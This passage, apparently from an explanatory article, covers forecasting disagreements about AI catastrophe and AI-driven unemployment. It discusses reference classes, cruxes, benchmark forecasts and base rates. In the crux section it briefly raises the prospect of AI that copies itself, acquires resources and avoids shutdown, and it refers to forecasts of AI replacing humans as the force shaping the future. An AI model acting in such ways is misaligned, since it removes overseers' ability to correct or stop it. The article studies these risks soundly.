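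The worried participants came through the staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Other experts might have been easier to persuade. The small sample is also a reason for caution, although the 2022 tournament found the same lack of movement among 169 participants.

### Which claim needs the evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptical and worried participants started from different reference classes. The skeptics thought mainly of how slowly the world usually changes and how long new technologies take to spread. The worried participants thought of what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Participants also cited the Industrial Revolution, past growth from new technologies and the Y2K computer scare. Economists arguing about jobs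 and growth use some of the same precedents.

The skeptics and the worried participants both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would destroy a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

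Each side therefore multiplied a different chain of probabilities. One worried participant called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". The same difference can arise over jobs. Suppose one forecaster thinks that lasting mass unemployment requires four things: AI must be able to do most office work, firms must adopt it quickly, new kinds of work must fail to appear, and governments must fail to respond. If each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is:

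0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 13%

Another forecaster might think *avoiding* mass unemployment requires four things: adoption is gradual, new work appears in time, displaced workers can do it, and governments pay for the transition. If each has the same 60% probability, the chance of avoiding it is 13%, so the chance of mass unemployment is 87%.

The two forecasters may hold similar views about each item, but they disagree about whether one piece of good luck would be enough to prevent the harm or whether everything has to go right. Precedents can help with that narrower question. Many children of displaced farm workers found jobs without much government help, which suggests that new work alone was enough. In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest, new work appeared but went mostly to people other than those who had lost their jobs.

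Much of the disagreement about 2100 also came from different views of how quickly very capable AI would change the world, as does the disagreement between McCluskey and most of the economists. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

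### Searching for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would come soon and change people's minds. The researchers measured how much each question could be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

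For a typical pair, the calculation went as follows. The skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the worried participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, the worried participant would go up to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it were no, the worried participant would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The skeptic would hardly move either way. The skeptic gave a yes a 15% chance and the worried participant 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap was then:

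0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

One of the best questions found would reduce the disagreement by about one point, or 5%, mostly because seven uneventful years would gradually reassure the worried participant.

Economic news would help even less. A question about near-term GDP growth removed less than 0.1% of the typical pair's disagreement, and one about whether growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 would be expected to widen it. One worried participant said that such a year would lower the risk to perhaps 25%, because advanced AI would have arrived and people would have survived it. By the same logic, that participant's estimate has to rise if no such year comes, while a skeptic would probably find its absence reassuring.

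The skeptics and the worried participants also trusted different people. The most informative event for the typical skeptic would be superforecasters becoming more worried. For the worried participants, one of the most informative would be well-known AI safety researchers halving their estimates, but the typical skeptic would learn nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, and each side expected only its own kind of people to recognize such evidence.

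### When the trend itself speeds up

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews them, including four about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

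| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more, which agrees with Benjamin Todd's later review. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere between these two figures.

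This is a less clear case against starting from past rates than it looks, because "past rates" can mean several things when a trend is speeding up. Suppose a test score was 5 two years ago, 10 last year and 20 now. The same record gives a forecast for next year of 20 if the score doesn't change, 30 if it repeats the latest gain, and 40 if it doubles again. The forecaster has to decide whether the level, the yearly gain or the growth rate will stay constant.

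On the other questions in the review, forecasters made the opposite mistake of expecting a break from the past that did not come. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tons in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

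As the tournament was starting in June 2022, the acceleration in AI had already appeared in the data, whereas the acceleration in carbon capture existed mainly in company plans and government targets. That month, Google's Minerva model scored 50% on the MATH benchmark, compared with about 7% for the best model a year earlier. These two mistakes can't establish a rule, but they suggest giving more weight to measured acceleration than to announced plans for it.

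By that standard, the evidence on jobs is ambiguous. Since the start of 2025, US labor force participation has fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points a year, about twice the average pace since 2000. But it also fell by 0.4 points a year between 2010 and 2015, when nobody attributed the decline to AI.

### Why base rates still deserve a hearing

The same review contains the strongest argument for simple rules. Over all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did far better than members of the public, but they failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Much economic data also changes slowly, so the result probably applies to participation and growth in ordinary years.

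*Predicting elections* combines the forecasts of experts and polls with a forecast based on past elections and conditions such as the state of the economy. It reports that the combination cut the experts' errors by 24% and the polls' errors by 19%. The experts had been following the polls and paying too little attention to how earlier elections under similar conditions had turned out.

One participant in the 2023 project proposed a reference class of long arguments about vague concepts such as intelligence, with no direct evidence for any step. Such arguments are often wrong. The participants who were worried about AI agreed that many people had predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out to matter little. But they replied that a base rate is a poor guide if AI changes the world radically enough, and that different reference classes give different starting points, so nobody should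 begin from near-certainty.

Past false alarms can also be hard to classify. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their software before Y2K, and nobody knows how much damage they prevented. Skeptics who count Y2K as a false alarm because planes didn't fall from the sky on January 1, 2000 assume that the warnings were wrong rather than that people acted on them. The same doubt will apply if governments respond strongly to the threat of unemployment from AI and the unemployment never arrives.

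In the institute's review, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the review doesn't show which side to believe about the long run. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One of them, on labor force participation in the OECD countries, will be the tournament's first direct test on a subject close to the dispute over jobs.

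### Practices with some support

Listing several past cases before estimating has the best experimental support. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that people should list cases on their own, record how each one ended, and let a fixed rule turn the list into a forecast. The bot makers' results suggest counting the cases instead of estimating their frequency from memory.

Combining forecasts improves accuracy more than most changes to how individuals reason. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. This gain doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right reference class, though the method of combining forecasts matters when they are far apart. The median still underestimates an accelerating trend if nearly all forecasters do, as happened with the AI questions.

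Naming the evidence that would change one's mind is harder to judge. It removed little of the disagreement about extinction, but forecasts about jobs resolve sooner, and an early result can be more closely connected to the final one. Take two forecasters who give a 6% and a 40% chance that participation will fall by three points by November 2031. They agree to check whether it has fallen by at least one point, to 60.8% or lower, by November 2028. Their answers, which are invented, might look like this:

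| | Forecaster at 6% | Forecaster at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a one-point fall by 2028 | 15% | 50% |
| Chance of the three-point fall if it happens | 20% | 65% |
| Chance of the three-point fall if it doesn't | 3.5% | 15% |

The combined chance of a one-point fall is 30%, by the method Rosenberg and colleagues used. The gap between the forecasters would be 45 points after a fall and 11.5 points without one, so the expected gap is:

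0.30 × 45 + 0.70 × 11.5 = 21.6 points

That is more than a third less than the original 34 points. The early check works because a large fall in participation would usually begin with a smaller one. It would be much less useful if the forecasters expected a sudden collapse after 2028.

People don't always predict their own changes of mind correctly. The worried participants said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered them that spring because of policy. Writing down the new probability in advance is therefore safer than promising to reconsider.

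Forecasting under stated scenarios separates disagreements about AI from disagreements about its effects, as the decomposition of the 2026 survey did. But conditional forecasts can be fragile. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the worried participants spent ten minutes on the question, they treated this as one of the most alarming developments on the list. When they spent an hour on it, the scenario lowered their median estimate of the risk from 28.4% to 17%, perhaps because some thought that such events would force governments to act. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

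A simple check catches some errors. The forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the chance of that scenario, must add up to the forecaster's overall figure. The worried participant in the METR calculation passes:

0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%

The researchers dropped 2% of the conditional forecasts because they were inconsistent. The consistency check only tests whether the numbers fit together, so a forecaster who has misjudged both scenarios can still pass it.

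If the classes still give very different estimates, a single number may hide the disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers don't have to ask experts for a probability when there is little evidence to base it on, and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty. For the participation question, a forecaster could report both the 6% from the American record and the 40% from places where one shock destroyed much of the work, and say what would have to be true about AI for each to apply. A ministry could then ask whether a plan that makes sense at 6% would still be tolerable at 40%.
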